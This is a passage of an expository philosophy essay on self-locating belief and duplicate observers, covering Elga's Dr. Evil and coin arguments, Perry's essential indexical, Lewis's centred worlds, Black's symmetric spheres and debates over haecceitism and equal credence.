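# Identical observers and self-location: whether copies can be treated as interchangeable, and what follows for self-interest

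## What it means not to know which copy you are

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. Most people form such beliefs easily because nobody else shares their memories and surroundings. For harder cases, philosophers usually imagine copies, which are several observers whose experiences and apparent memories are the same at the time in question. One of these observers might know everything about what the world is like and still not know which copy she is. Some philosophers hold that she should then consider herself equally likely to be each of them. A further, more contested claim is that if nothing in the world distinguishes her from her copies, she has no good reason to care about herself more than about them.

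In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga describes a man named Al who goes to sleep knowing that researchers will duplicate him and his surroundings overnight. In the morning, Al and his duplicate wake in states that feel exactly alike. The duplicate has Al's apparent memories, so he also seems to remember knowing the plan. Each man is therefore sure that there are two of them, and unsure only whether he is Al.

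A man who wakes in one of these rooms can ask how likely he is to be the original, what he should do, and whether he should care only about his own good or also about the other man's. People easily confuse these questions. Elga's villain, Dr. Evil, says that he doesn't care about duplicates and, at the same time, that he is certain he isn't one. Elga separates the questions. He holds that what a person ought to do depends both on what he ought to believe and on how his beliefs and values together ought to guide him.

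Suppose, as an invented example, that each room has a button, and the first press of either button raises Al's well-being by 3 units and lowers the duplicate's by 2. Let p be the waking man's credence that he is Al, where a credence is a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If he counts only his own good, the expected value of pressing is 3p − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.4. He therefore has to estimate how likely he is to be Al before he can decide. If he counts both men's good equally, the value of pressing is 3 − 2 = 1, whatever p is. So a selfish man and an impartial man can agree about their situation, both putting p at 0.3, and yet only the impartial man will press the button.

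### The shopper and the word "I"

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Perry finally realised that the sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to rearrange it.

Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Then he came to believe "I am making a mess", and this made him stop. The word "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry argues that no other word or phrase can replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. A description such as "the bearded philosopher in the Safeway" has the same problem,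 and it might not even fit him, since he could have shaved that morning and forgotten. Pointing isn't enough either. If he had seen himself in a mirror and taken the reflection for someone else, he could have pointed and truly said "He is making a mess", then pushed his cart faster to catch the man.

The same is true of "now." A professor knows all morning that his meeting begins at noon, but he gets up only when he comes to believe that it begins now. Perry also imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They would mark the same sentences in the book as true, so they cannot be disagreeing about anything in it.

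Al and his duplicate have a harder problem than the shopper, who only had to look in his cart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), people in ordinary situations nearly always have some description that they take to fit only themselves, so learning an ordinary fact about whoever fits it can end their ignorance. The waking man has no such description, because he expects the man in the other room to be noticing whatever he notices about himself.

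### Two gods who know every fact

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes an extreme case of this ignorance. Two gods inhabit one world, and they know exactly which world it is, so they know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well and so cannot tell where they are looking from. If one of them found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would know more than he did before, but he would not have learned any new truth about the world.

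Lewis does little to prove that such gods are possible, so a sceptical reader may prefer a more realistic case that Perry devised and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A bear attacks a hiker called John while his companion David looks on. Both believe that the bear is attacking John and not David, but John curls into a ball and David runs for help. They have the same picture of the world but different beliefs about which person in it they are.

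Haecceitists think that an individual's identity is something over and above all its qualities. They can argue that the gods' ignorance is ignorance about the world after all. Besides the gods' world W, they may say, there is a world V just like it except that the gods have traded places, and a god who does not know which mountain he lives on does not know whether his world is W or V. Lewis replies that even if there is such a world, the god on the tallest mountain could know for certain that he lives in W and still not know which of its two mountains he lives on. This reply seems right, and it also applies to Al. Even if exchanging Al and his duplicate produced a different possible world, the waking man could know which of the two worlds was actual without knowing which of its inhabitants he was.

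### Centred worlds

Most writers describe these predicaments with centred worlds, a device that Lewis traces to W. V. Quine. Quine considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get on to a roof. In a world with many similar cats, one may be safe on a roof while another is in the dog's jaws, so it makes no sense to ask whether the cat wants or fears that world as a whole. Quine's remedy was to mark a point in the world, the centre of gravity of the cat's pineal gland. Lewis proposed marking an inhabitant instead. For Elga, a centred world is a possible world together with a designated individual and time. A possible world is a completely specific way for things to be, and adding the individual and time makes it a completely specific predicament to be in.

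Al and the duplicate wake at the same moment, so the notation can leave out the time. Let w be the world in which the experiment goes as planned, a the original and b the duplicate. The waking man's two possibilities are (w, a) and (w, b). An ordinary claim about the world, such as "the researchers made one duplicate", is true at both pairs or false at both, but "I am Al" is true at (w, a) and false at (w, b). Ordinary information can therefore rule out whole worlds, but the man cannot use it to work out which centre of w he is.

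If the man is certain that w is actual, his credences must satisfy

P(w, a) + P(w, b) = 1.

If he is less than certain, the two credences must add up to his credence in w. The probability axioms require nothing more, so he satisfies them whether he splits his credence evenly or is nine-tenths sure that he is Al.

Emily Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, calls this pure self-locating uncertainty: all the candidate centred worlds belong to a single possible world. She contrasts it with a superficial kind. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is seems to be asking where he is in time, but in each possible world he woke at just one time that morning, so he is really asking which world is actual. Anyone else could ask the same question about him. (The Sleeping Beauty problem mixes the two kinds.)

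Keeping a case pure takes some care. In one of Adlam's examples, experimenters make two copies of a woman, destroy the original, and dye one copy's hair blue and the other's green. If the description leaves open whether the copy on the left has the blue hair, there are two possible worlds to consider. If it puts blue on the left and green on the right, each copy can wonder only which of the two she is. The example also shows that copies can differ, here in hair color and position, as long as nothing in either one's experience gives her a clue about which she is.

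Centred worlds also fit into decision theory. Lewis describes an amnesiac called Lingens, another of Perry's characters, who knows that he is in one of two libraries and that there is a lost amnesiac in each. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener, Harvard's library. Each man may go up or down, which gives four kinds of world, and Lingens may be either man, which gives eight cases. A world in which both go down is good for him if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man at Widener. His preferences therefore have to rank centred worlds rather than worlds.

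Lewis was too optimistic in thinking that decision theory would need very little change beyond this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now generally agree that the standard Bayesian rules for revising credences need amendment, because under conditionalization, the best known of them, anyone who becomes certain of something stays certain of it forever. In the evening Al is certain that he is Al. If Elga is right, he should no longer be certain in the morning, but conditionalization cannot remove his certainty.

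Desires can be self-locating too. Lewis imagines that the two gods want to live in exactly the world they are in. Each may still not care which god he is. If one of them also wanted to be the god with the manna, he would want something more, but he would not want the world to be any different. Similarly, the waking man in Al's room may want Al to prosper, which is a desire about how the world goes, or he may want to prosper himself, whichever man he turns out to be. Selfishness in the ordinary sense is the second desire, and the two can conflict when people are unsure who they are.

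### The dispute over content

Perry and Lewis both rejected the traditional view that belief is simply a relation between a person and a proposition, which is true or false for everyone alike. Lewis held that what one believes is a property, so believing "I am Al" means ascribing to oneself the property of being Al. Perry kept propositions but distinguished what a person believes from the state he is in when he believes it. On Perry's account, if Al and his duplicate both think "I am Al", they are in the same state, but Al believes something true about himself while his duplicate believes something false about himself.

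In *First-Person Propositions*, Caie and Ninan (2025) defend propositions against Lewis, mainly by arguing that his view makes agreement hard to explain. If David Hume and a madman both believe "I am Hume", they ascribe the same property to themselves, yet they do not agree. Caie and Ninan still accept that people ascribe properties to themselves, but try to explain this through the propositions people believe. The simplest version of their approach implies that no one can be ignorant of who they are. On balance, they prefer a version with a richer stock of propositions, which allows such ignorance.

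Others doubt that there is anything special to explain. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever compare the shopper to someone who doesn't realise that Superman is Clark Kent, which is a familiar puzzle that has nothing to do with "I". They also trace differences in behaviour to differences in ability. If Mike's trousers are on fire, Mike can drop and roll, but his friend can't do it for him. Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant.

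The arguments about copies do not depend on which account of first-person belief is correct. P(w, a) can stand for the man's credence in a property, his confidence in the thought "I am Al", or his credence in a special first-person proposition. Someone who thinks the case is just another version of the Superman puzzle can still ask how confident the waking man should be that "the original" and "the man in this bed" refer to the same person.

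### From symmetry to value

The case for treating copies as interchangeable begins with a symmetry. If two copies are enough alike, swapping them in a description of the world changes no fact that can be stated without an indexical. (Al and his duplicate are not quite symmetric in this way, since the researchers made only one of them overnight.) The argument moves from this symmetry to equal credence, then to a way of choosing, and finally to the claim that neither copy should value his own good above the other's.

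Each step needs a premise that the one before does not supply. The symmetry is a feature of how the situation is described, so it takes a further argument to show that a man with no evidence either way *must* split his credence evenly and is not merely free to. Getting from credence to choice requires an account of what he is trying to achieve, and of what he should make of the fact that the man in the other room is reasoning just as he is. The last step, from not knowing which one he is to not caring, is the hardest to justify. One of Lewis's gods could be wholly unsure which mountain he lives on and still badly want it to be the tallest. Showing that he is mistaken would require the premise that a person may care only about differences that appear in a description of the world without the word "I", and a selfish god has no obvious reason to accept that.

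## What swapping two identical observers leaves unchanged

"Swapping" two observers can mean three different things, which are easily confused. Suppose we list every fact about Al's experiment, using a for Al and b for his duplicate. The list would include "a went to bed last night" and "researchers made b overnight". Suppose we then exchange the two letters throughout. If we also let a stand for the duplicate and b for Al, we have only renamed the two men. The new list is as true as the old one and describes the same situation. We could do this with any two things, including Al and his pillow, so it doesn't show that Al and his duplicate are alike in any way.

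If the letters keep their meanings instead, the new list contains the false claim that researchers made Al overnight. Exchanging the letters produces such falsehoods for most pairs of things, but occasionally it gives back the original list. For example, it would not change a list consisting only of "a is two miles from b, and b is two miles from a". A swap that gives back the complete list is a symmetry of the model.

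An experiential swap preserves much less, only the entries about what someone sees, feels or seems to remember. Swapping Al and his duplicate when they wake meets this weaker condition. If the list includes experiences, every symmetry of the model also preserves them, but many experiential swaps are not symmetries.

### Black's two spheres

The philosopher Max Black gave the best-known example of a full symmetry in *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952). He imagined a universe that contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter and alike in temperature, colour and everything else. Their centres are, say, two miles apart. Swapping the spheres leaves every part of this description unchanged.

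Black's paper is a dialogue between two speakers, A and B. A holds that two things can never have all their properties in common, and so looks for an entry on the list that the swap would change. A first suggests the property of being identical with a, which sphere a has and sphere b lacks. B answers that this tells us only that a is a. "Being identical with a" also names a particular sphere, and if the list included such properties, no swap of two things could ever be a symmetry. The list should therefore contain only qualitative properties and relations, which do not depend on any specific individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) gives having a mass of five grams as an example of a qualitative property and being five feet from Napoleon as an example of a non-qualitative one.

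A then points out that each sphere is at some distance from the other but at no distance from itself, and B replies that this is true of both. When A appeals to their places, B replies that in this universe the places differ only because different spheres occupy them. B also refuses to let A talk about "sphere a", because to name a spider in the garden, one has to catch it or describe it uniquely, and A can do neither with a sphere. A traveller could arrive and call the spheres Castor and Pollux, but B objects that the universe would then be different from the one he described.

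Calosi and Varzi's *Back to Black* continues the dialogue with a rival reading, on which a single sphere is in two places at once. Someone living on that sphere would presumably be one person in two places, with nobody to swap with. Their B objects that A cannot distinguish such a universe from one with a single sphere in a single place. The objection seems good, and the rest of this discussion assumes that there are two spheres.

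Black's character B also imagines a universe with people in it, where everything on one side of a plane is duplicated on the other, so that the Battle of Waterloo happens twice and Napoleon surrenders in two places. A points out that one Napoleon would have his heart on the left and the other on the right. B therefore switches to a universe in which everything has a double at an equal distance on the opposite side of a central point. This doesn't solve the problem in three dimensions, because reflecting every point through a centre still turns left hands into right hands. A half turn about an axis preserves handedness, so a universe unchanged by that rotation could contain two Napoleons with their hearts on the left.

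A symmetry of such a universe has to swap more than the two Napoleons. If each is on horseback and we swap only the men, each ends up on the other's horse, and the entry "this Napoleon rides this horse" no longer holds. We also have to swap the horses, the saddles, the marshals and the battlefields. Two observers are fully symmetric only if their entire surroundings match as well.

### The moon and the laboratory

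In Elga's main example, the two observers are in different surroundings. Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message explaining that it has made a duplicate of him, Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. At every moment Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so both are now reading the message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies or misleads.

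Swapping the two men preserves how everything feels to each of them at that moment, but very little else. The man on the moon really grew up as a young evil mastermind, and only he can destroy the Earth. The man on Earth only seems to remember that childhood, and only he is at risk of torture. Elga calls two centred worlds "similar" when they belong to the same possible world and their marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states at the marked times. This definition doesn't require the two individuals to have the same surroundings, history or future.

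Even if a swap only has to preserve what the copies experience, a small difference between them can rule it out. In Adlam's hair-dye example, neither copy can feel which colour her hair is. Adlam then supposes that one of the dyes stings. The woman who wakes with sore eyes may still not know her hair colour, but she can now describe herself as the one with sore eyes, so she is now asking a question about the world, namely which dye stings.

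### A proof of equal credence

For fully symmetric observers, there is a short proof that each should divide her credence equally. Let w be the world that the observer knows to be actual, and let π be a swap that exchanges a and b, along with whatever else has to move. Write π(w) for the description that results. The proof has two premises:

1. The observer's credence that she is x depends only on the non-indexical structure of the world and on x's position in it. Call this credence f(w, x). Relabelling the world and x together leaves the structure alone, so f(w, x) = f(π(w), π(x)).
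2. The swap is a symmetry, so π(w) = w.

Since π(a) = b, it follows that

Cr(I am a) = f(w, a) = f(π(w), π(a)) = f(w, b) = Cr(I am b).

If she must be one of the two observers, her credence in being each is ½. The same reasoning works for larger groups when the symmetries can move any observer to any other's position. For example, if five identical rooms are evenly spaced around a circle and all face the centre, a fifth of a turn moves each room to the next one's position, so her credence in being each occupant is 1/5.

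The result is weaker when the arrangement has less symmetry. Suppose four rooms are in a straight row, and a half turn about the midpoint swaps the outer two with each other and the inner two with each other. The proof requires equal credence within each pair, but it doesn't determine how credence is divided between the pairs. Credences of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 along the row meet this requirement, and so do credences of 0.25 for each room, even if all four occupants have exactly the same experiences.

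In the case of the moon and the laboratory, the proof fails at the second premise. "a is on the moon" is true before the swap and false after it, so π(w) is not w. The first premise alone does not rule out unequal credences. A man in this situation who always gives 0.9 to being the one on the moon and 0.1 to being the one in the laboratory satisfies it, because his rule depends only on non-indexical structure. To criticise him, one has to add that differences neither man can detect should not affect their credences.

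Elga's indifference principle, on which similar centred worlds deserve equal credence, would fill this gap, but it needs an argument of its own. Jones and Müller (2024) note in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* that the laws of probability do not imply the principle, and they think Elga's reasoning relies on a further intuition that the two copies are "on equal footing". The principle is still disputed, and *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) examines views that prescribe some bias between positions in the same world. According to the paper, such a bias has attractive anti-sceptical features but leads to puzzles about how credences should defer to known chances.

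One can also reject the first premise, even for perfectly symmetric observers. Adlam argues that symmetries in a set-up are no guide to how an observer should divide her credence, because no physical process places her in one position rather than another. If Adlam is right, the symmetries don't influence where the observer finds herself, and an uneven division of credence need not reflect anything in the structure of the world.

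Black's point about names raises another difficulty. Dr. Evil can describe both candidates when he wonders whether he is the man on the moon or the man in the laboratory. Each description fits only one of them, so no symmetry can carry one to the other. The proof therefore never applies to hypotheses that an observer can state in purely qualitative terms. It does apply in Black's universe, but there it is unclear what an observer would be wondering. She can call her own sphere "this one" and the other "that one", and she already knows that she is on this one. To wonder whether she is on Castor, she needs a name that has been attached to one sphere and not the other. Al can easily state his question only because he and his duplicate differ in ways that can be described, and the proof doesn't apply to him because of those differences.

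### Whether a swap makes a different world

Two people might also exchange their whole lives, as haecceitists imagine Lewis's two gods doing. Nobody could describe the difference without referring to a particular god. Haecceitists count it as a different way for the world to be, while anti-haecceitists deny that worlds can differ only in which individual plays which role.

This exchange of roles leaves every qualitative fact about the world unchanged, as a symmetry does, but a symmetry also requires the two individuals to have matching roles to begin with. One can imagine an exchange of roles between any pair, however unlike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions extreme haecceitists who would allow Napoleon and a poached egg to trade places. In Black's universe, exchanging the spheres doesn't even change which sphere has which qualities or relations. To count the result as a different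 world, a haecceitist would have to treat places as things in their own right, so that each sphere could have been where the other is.

Haecceitists may also restrict which exchanges are possible. On one popular view, a living thing's biological origins are essential to it, so nobody could have had different parents. If so, Al could not have been the man the researchers made overnight, and a world where the two men swap roles would be impossible, whether or not haecceitism is true.

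The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes an argument for haecceitism by Robert Adams. World w₁ contains two indiscernible globes, Castor and Pollux, which both last forever. World w₂ is the same until a certain time, when Castor ceases to exist. In w₃, Pollux ceases to exist instead. Worlds w₂ and w₃ do not differ qualitatively. But suppose a person lives on Castor and has an indiscernible twin on Pollux. Adams says that for her, the difference between w₂ and w₃ is the difference between being annihilated and somebody else being annihilated.

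Anti-haecceitists can reply that what we can imagine is not always possible, or that we have misdescribed what we are imagining. The second reply is plausible here. The person on Castor can imagine from the inside that her globe vanishes, and she can imagine that it survives while the other one vanishes. These are two predicaments, but a single world in which one globe vanishes contains both. Adams's case shows that she needs to distinguish between two centres, but it would take a further argument to show that there are two possible worlds.

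Roderick Chisholm gave another argument, which doesn't rely on imagining anything from the inside. According to the Bible, Adam died at 930 and Noah at 950, but Adam could surely have lived to 931 and Noah only to 949. If each could always have been slightly more like the other, then after enough small changes Adam has all of Noah's qualities and Noah has all of Adam's. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the small steps or deny that they add up.

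In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis tried to keep the two possibilities without needing two worlds, an approach he called "haecceitism on the cheap". Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2013), in *Possible Worlds and the Objective World*, explains the idea with a universe whose history runs for 14 billion years and then repeats exactly. You might be living in either run. On Lewis's theory, what could have happened to you depends on your counterparts, the individuals in possible worlds who resemble you in the right way. This universe contains two people exactly like you, one in each run, and both are your counterparts, so a single possible world gives you two possibilities.

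Counterparts sometimes have to be chosen in groups, for much the same reason that Napoleon's horse had to move with him. Suppose that Chelsea Clinton could not have had any mother but Hillary. The repeating universe contains two mother-daughter pairs like them. If we chose each woman's counterpart separately, we might match Chelsea with the second daughter and Hillary with the first mother, and wrongly conclude that Chelsea could have had a different mother. Russell avoids this by choosing counterparts for the pair together.

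Russell also raises a serious objection. Philosophers normally assume that something is possible exactly when it is true at some possible world. "I live in the first run" and "I live in the second run" cannot both be true at the same world, so if both are possible, Lewis needs two worlds after all. A defender can answer that claims about particular individuals are true or false only at a world together with a choice of counterparts. But then those combinations fill the role that philosophers wanted possible worlds to fill, and it is no longer obvious why the number of worlds matters. Russell thinks that worlds still have a separate role in metaphysics and defends a version of the view on that basis.

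Lewis's proposal lets an observer who doesn't know which copy she is treat "I am on the globe that vanishes" and "I am on the globe that survives" as different possibilities without taking a side on haecceitism. This works because a world together with a choice of counterpart for her has the same form as a centred world.

### Invariance and equivariance

The distinction between a world and an individual in it also matters for values. Let V(w, x) be the value of world w when x is the marked individual, the one who says "I". A value is invariant under a swap if relabelling only the world leaves it unchanged, and equivariant if relabelling the world and the marked individual together leaves it unchanged.

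Adams's globes illustrate the difference. Let c be the person on Castor and p her twin on Pollux. The swap π maps w₂, where Castor vanishes, to w₃, where Pollux vanishes, and it maps c to p. Suppose each twin cares only about her own survival, valuing it at 1 and her annihilation at 0.

| Condition | What changes | Requirement | A twin who cares only about her own survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | The world, with the same individual marked | V(w, x) = V(π(w), x) | Fails: V(w₂, c) = 0 but V(w₃, c) = 1 |
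| Equivariance | The world and the marked individual together | V(w, x) = V(π(w), π(x)) | Holds: V(w₂, c) = 0 and V(w₃, p) = 0 |

To test invariance, we compare c's own death with her twin's death, a difference that matters to a selfish person. To test equivariance, we compare c's death in w₂ with p's death in w₃. The marked individual is on the globe that vanishes in both of these worlds, so a selfish evaluation is the same for both.

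Wanting as many people as possible to survive meets both conditions, since one person survives in each world. If both twins instead care only about whether c survives, simply because she is c, their values violate both conditions, since V(w₂, c) is 0 but V(w₃, c) and V(w₃, p) are both 1. Equivariance thus excludes a preference that favors the same individual no matter who holds it, but allows each individual to prefer herself.

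In *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism*, David McFadzean (2025) argues against egoism using invariance, which he writes as V(h) = V(π·h), where h is a history of the world. His formula has no separate variable for the marked individual, so it cannot express equivariance.

The first premise of the symmetry proof is equivariance applied to credence. When applied to value in a fully symmetric world such as w₁, where both globes last forever, equivariance gives V(w₁, c) = V(w₁, p). This means only that c's life is as good for c as p's is for p, which is true however selfish they are.

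## The argument for equal credence between duplicates

The symmetry proof does not apply to Dr. Evil, because he is on the moon while his duplicate, Dup, is in a laboratory on Earth. Elga still concludes that each of them should be exactly as confident that he is Dr. Evil as that he is Dup. His argument uses a coin toss and works however different the two men's surroundings are.

### Whether Dr. Evil should surrender

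Before the message arrives, Dr. Evil might plan to ignore any duplicate that the Philosophy Defense Force makes and remain certain that he is Dr. Evil. The duplicate would be just as certain but, through bad luck, wrong.

Once Dr. Evil has read the message, he might think differently. He and Dup are in the same subjective state, so he can't be sure which of them he is. If he is Dup and refuses to surrender, the Force will torture him, and his plans for the Earth are not worth that risk.

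Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender, and supports this with an example from Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. He knows he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that the two awakenings will feel exactly alike because by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first. When he wakes at 1:00, he should be unsure which of the two times it is.

One might object that O'Leary doesn't remember waking before, so he should trust his memory and conclude that it is 1:00. Elga replies that people should trust their memories only when they have no special reason to discount them. If you don't remember anyone tickling you in the last five minutes, you can normally conclude that nobody did. But if you were sure that you forget such things almost at once, the missing memory would be no evidence. O'Leary is in this position, because even at 2:00 he would not remember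 waking earlier. At 9:00 the previous evening, he was confident that nobody else would ever be in his exact state of mind, and that he would be in it only at that moment. At 1:00, he is confident that his state occurs twice, and that his apparent memories are misleading on one of those occasions.

Dr. Evil's position changes in the same way when he reads the message. Two men now seem to remember growing up as an evil mastermind, and one of them never did. Elga assumes Dr. Evil is confident that the Force can copy memories but cannot make them up, so he can still be sure that somebody had that childhood. He is unsure only whether it was him. Similarly, someone who knows that her memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear was transplanted should believe that somebody once held the bear, but not that she did.

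### The indifference principle

Dr. Evil could accept all this and still think it much more likely that he is on the moon. To rule this out, Elga needs his indifference principle, that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres have experiences that feel the same from the inside. If O'Leary is sure that one of his two awakenings is happening now, he should give each a credence of ½. Dr. Evil should likewise give a credence of ½ to being Dup.

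The principle must be restricted to a single possible world, because otherwise any two centred worlds that felt the same from the inside would deserve equal credence. Elga calls this stronger claim absurd. If a brain in a vat in some other possible world has experiences just like yours, the stronger claim would require you to think it just as likely that you are that brain as that you are in your actual situation. Elga's own principle lets you think one of those situations far more probable than the other, because they belong to different worlds. If you give a credence of 0.99 to a world where nobody else is in your state, and 0.01 to a world where two people are in that state, the principle requires only that you divide the 0.01 evenly, giving 0.005 to each person.

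As a result, the principle treats two kinds of sceptical worry differently. If nothing existed except one deluded brain, most of your beliefs about the world would be false, and Elga thinks it reasonable to give this possibility very little credence even though your evidence can't rule it out. He contrasts it with a story that Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that they are all receiving their experiences from a program called "Maintenance Man Dusts Brains in Vats". If he is confident that some of the brains are in states just like his own, he already believes in a world that contains both him and them. He could be one of those brains without being wrong about what the world is like. If there are 99 such brains, the principle requires him to be 99% confident that he is a brain in a vat.

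### Al and the coin

Elga develops his argument through three versions of Al's story. In Duplication, researchers copy Al overnight. In Toss and Duplication, they also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, but they copy Al and wake both men whichever way it lands. The coin has no effect on the copying, so a man who wakes in this version should be exactly as confident that he is Al as he would be in Duplication. Elga adds the coin because its known chances let him work out what the man should believe about himself.

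There are now four possibilities. Write HA for "the coin landed heads and I am Al", TA for "tails and I am Al", HD for "heads and I am the duplicate", and TD for "tails and I am the duplicate". Elga's three premises concern the credences P that a man should have when he wakes:

1. P(heads) = 0.1. He knew the chance of heads when he went to sleep, and waking up tells him nothing about the toss.
2. P(heads | HA or TA) = 0.1. If he found out that he was Al, he would learn nothing about the coin.
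3. P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1. Suppose he found out that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. He should still be 10% confident of heads.

By the definition of conditional probability, premises 2 and 3 become

P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = 0.1 and P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)] = 0.1.

The two fractions are equal and have the same non-zero numerator, so their denominators must be equal too, which means that P(TA) = P(TD). Premise 1 gives tails a total credence of 0.9, so each of these is 0.45. Putting P(TA) = 0.45 into the equation on the left gives P(HA) = 0.05. Heads has a total credence of 0.1, so P(HD) is also 0.05. Therefore

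P(I am Al) = P(HA) + P(TA) = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

Elga regards premises 1 and 2 as uncontroversial, and he defends premise 3 with another version of the story, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and copy Al as before, but in the morning they wake only one man. If the coin landed heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it landed tails, they wake the duplicate and put Al into a coma. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. According to Elga, he has the same evidence about the coin as a man in Toss and Duplication who has just learned this. Elga argues that the man in Coma should be 10% confident of heads, because he was 10% confident the night before and "has neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss outcome". If both claims are right, premise 3 is true.

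Elga describes Delayed Coma for readers who may doubt that the two cases match. Both men wake, and five minutes later the researchers put one of them into a coma, again using the toss to choose which one. A man who is still awake after that learns exactly what we suppose in premise 3. Elga claims that shortening the delay to thirty seconds would make no difference, and neither would removing it, which gives us Coma again.

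The objection about memory also arises in Coma. The man who wakes remembers being Al as a child. If he trusts this memory, he should be confident that he is Al, and therefore that the coin landed heads. Elga replies that Al had trouble getting to sleep the night before because he knew he would probably be put into a coma. If the objection were right, whoever woke up the next morning should announce with relief that he had made it. Al could even predict that, whichever way the coin landed, someone would wake up and be justified in being confident of heads. Elga thinks this can't be correct. The man knows that somebody was going to wake with these memories in any case, so he can't treat them as evidence about the coin.

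This is a good reply to someone who thinks the waking man should be nearly certain of heads. It is less effective against a compromise that Elga credits to Jim Pryor, on which the man's memories still count as weak evidence, so he should be slightly more than 10% confident of heads. Elga rejects the compromise too, but it would be much less strange for Al to predict that whoever wakes will be 12% confident of heads than to predict that he will be nearly certain.

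In real life, Al would be unsure of many things besides the coin and his identity. To cover such cases, Elga takes any two similar centred worlds, one centred on Al and one on the duplicate. He then considers Al's credences on the supposition that he is in one of these two situations, and Elga applies the coin argument to these conditional credences. If they are equal, the unconditional credences must be equal too. Elga says that an exactly analogous argument applies to O'Leary's two awakenings.

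### The charge of circularity

Premises 1 and 2 leave open how confident the waking man should be that he is Al. Call this credence p. If he treats the coin as irrelevant to who he is, he has

P(HA) = 0.1p, P(TA) = 0.9p, P(HD) = 0.1(1 − p) and P(TD) = 0.9(1 − p).

These credences satisfy premises 1 and 2 whenever p is above zero. Premise 3 therefore has to do all the work of fixing p. Using the same four credences,

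P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1p / [0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)].

| Credence p that he is Al | Credence in heads, given HA or TD |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.55 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 92% |

The result is 10% only when p is 0.5. If the man was already 90% sure that he was Al, he should become 50% confident of heads, because he now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. The table also shows a drawback of Pryor's compromise, which is that a man who is 12% confident of heads must be about 55% confident that he is Al.

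Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, conclude from a calculation like this that Elga's reasoning is circular. They accept premises 1 and 2, and they agree that Coma is a fair test of premise 3. But they argue that the man who wakes in Coma has both lost and gained relevant information. He went to sleep certain that he was Al, and he has lost that certainty. He has gained information because his identity and the coin are now perfectly correlated. If he is nearly sure that he is Al, he should be nearly sure of heads. He can justify staying at 10% only by assuming that he is equally likely to be either man, which is what Elga set out to prove.

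Azhar and colleagues also repeat Elga's algebra without assuming that the answer in Coma is 10%. An answer of 10% gives p = 0.5, and an answer of 50% gives p = 0.9. In general, we get back whatever value of p we used to work out the answer in Coma. This holds for a coin with any chance of heads other than 0 or 1. Elga's algebra is correct, but it doesn't determine which value of p to start with.

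Jones and Müller explain the difficulty with an example that doesn't involve copies. A coin toss and a lottery are unrelated, but you can still learn about one from information about both. Suppose the coin has a 10% chance of heads and your ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. You then learn that either the coin landed heads and you won, or it landed tails and you lost. You should now be almost certain that it landed tails, because the chance of heads has fallen to about one in nine million. Elga's argument therefore needs more than the fact that the coin has nothing to do with who the man is, as Jones and Müller point out.

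Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, had already compared Elga's reasoning to a well-known mistake about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty door from the other two and offers to let the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three. If the contestant has picked door 1, for example, the host is twice as likely to open door 3 when the prize is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1. Many people miss this because they reason that two doors remain and the host was going to open an empty one whatever happened.

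The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't show that 10% is the wrong answer in Coma. If the man is 90% sure that he is Al, he should consider himself nine times as likely to wake if the coin lands heads as if it lands tails, so he shouldn't stay at 10%. He should stay at 10% if he thinks he is equally likely to be either man, because he should then consider himself just as likely to wake after heads as after tails.

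None of this shows that the indifference principle is false. Azhar and colleagues think it reasonable for Al to divide his credence equally when he has no reason to favour either possibility, and they plan to use a similar principle in cosmology. They even agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, provided that he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans. But they deny that anyone could *deduce* equal credence from the thought experiments. Other researchers had thought that Elga did this. Azhar and colleagues quote Carroll and Sebens, who described equal credence as "derived from seemingly innocuous principles of rational reasoning".

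### Whether the third premise can stand on its own

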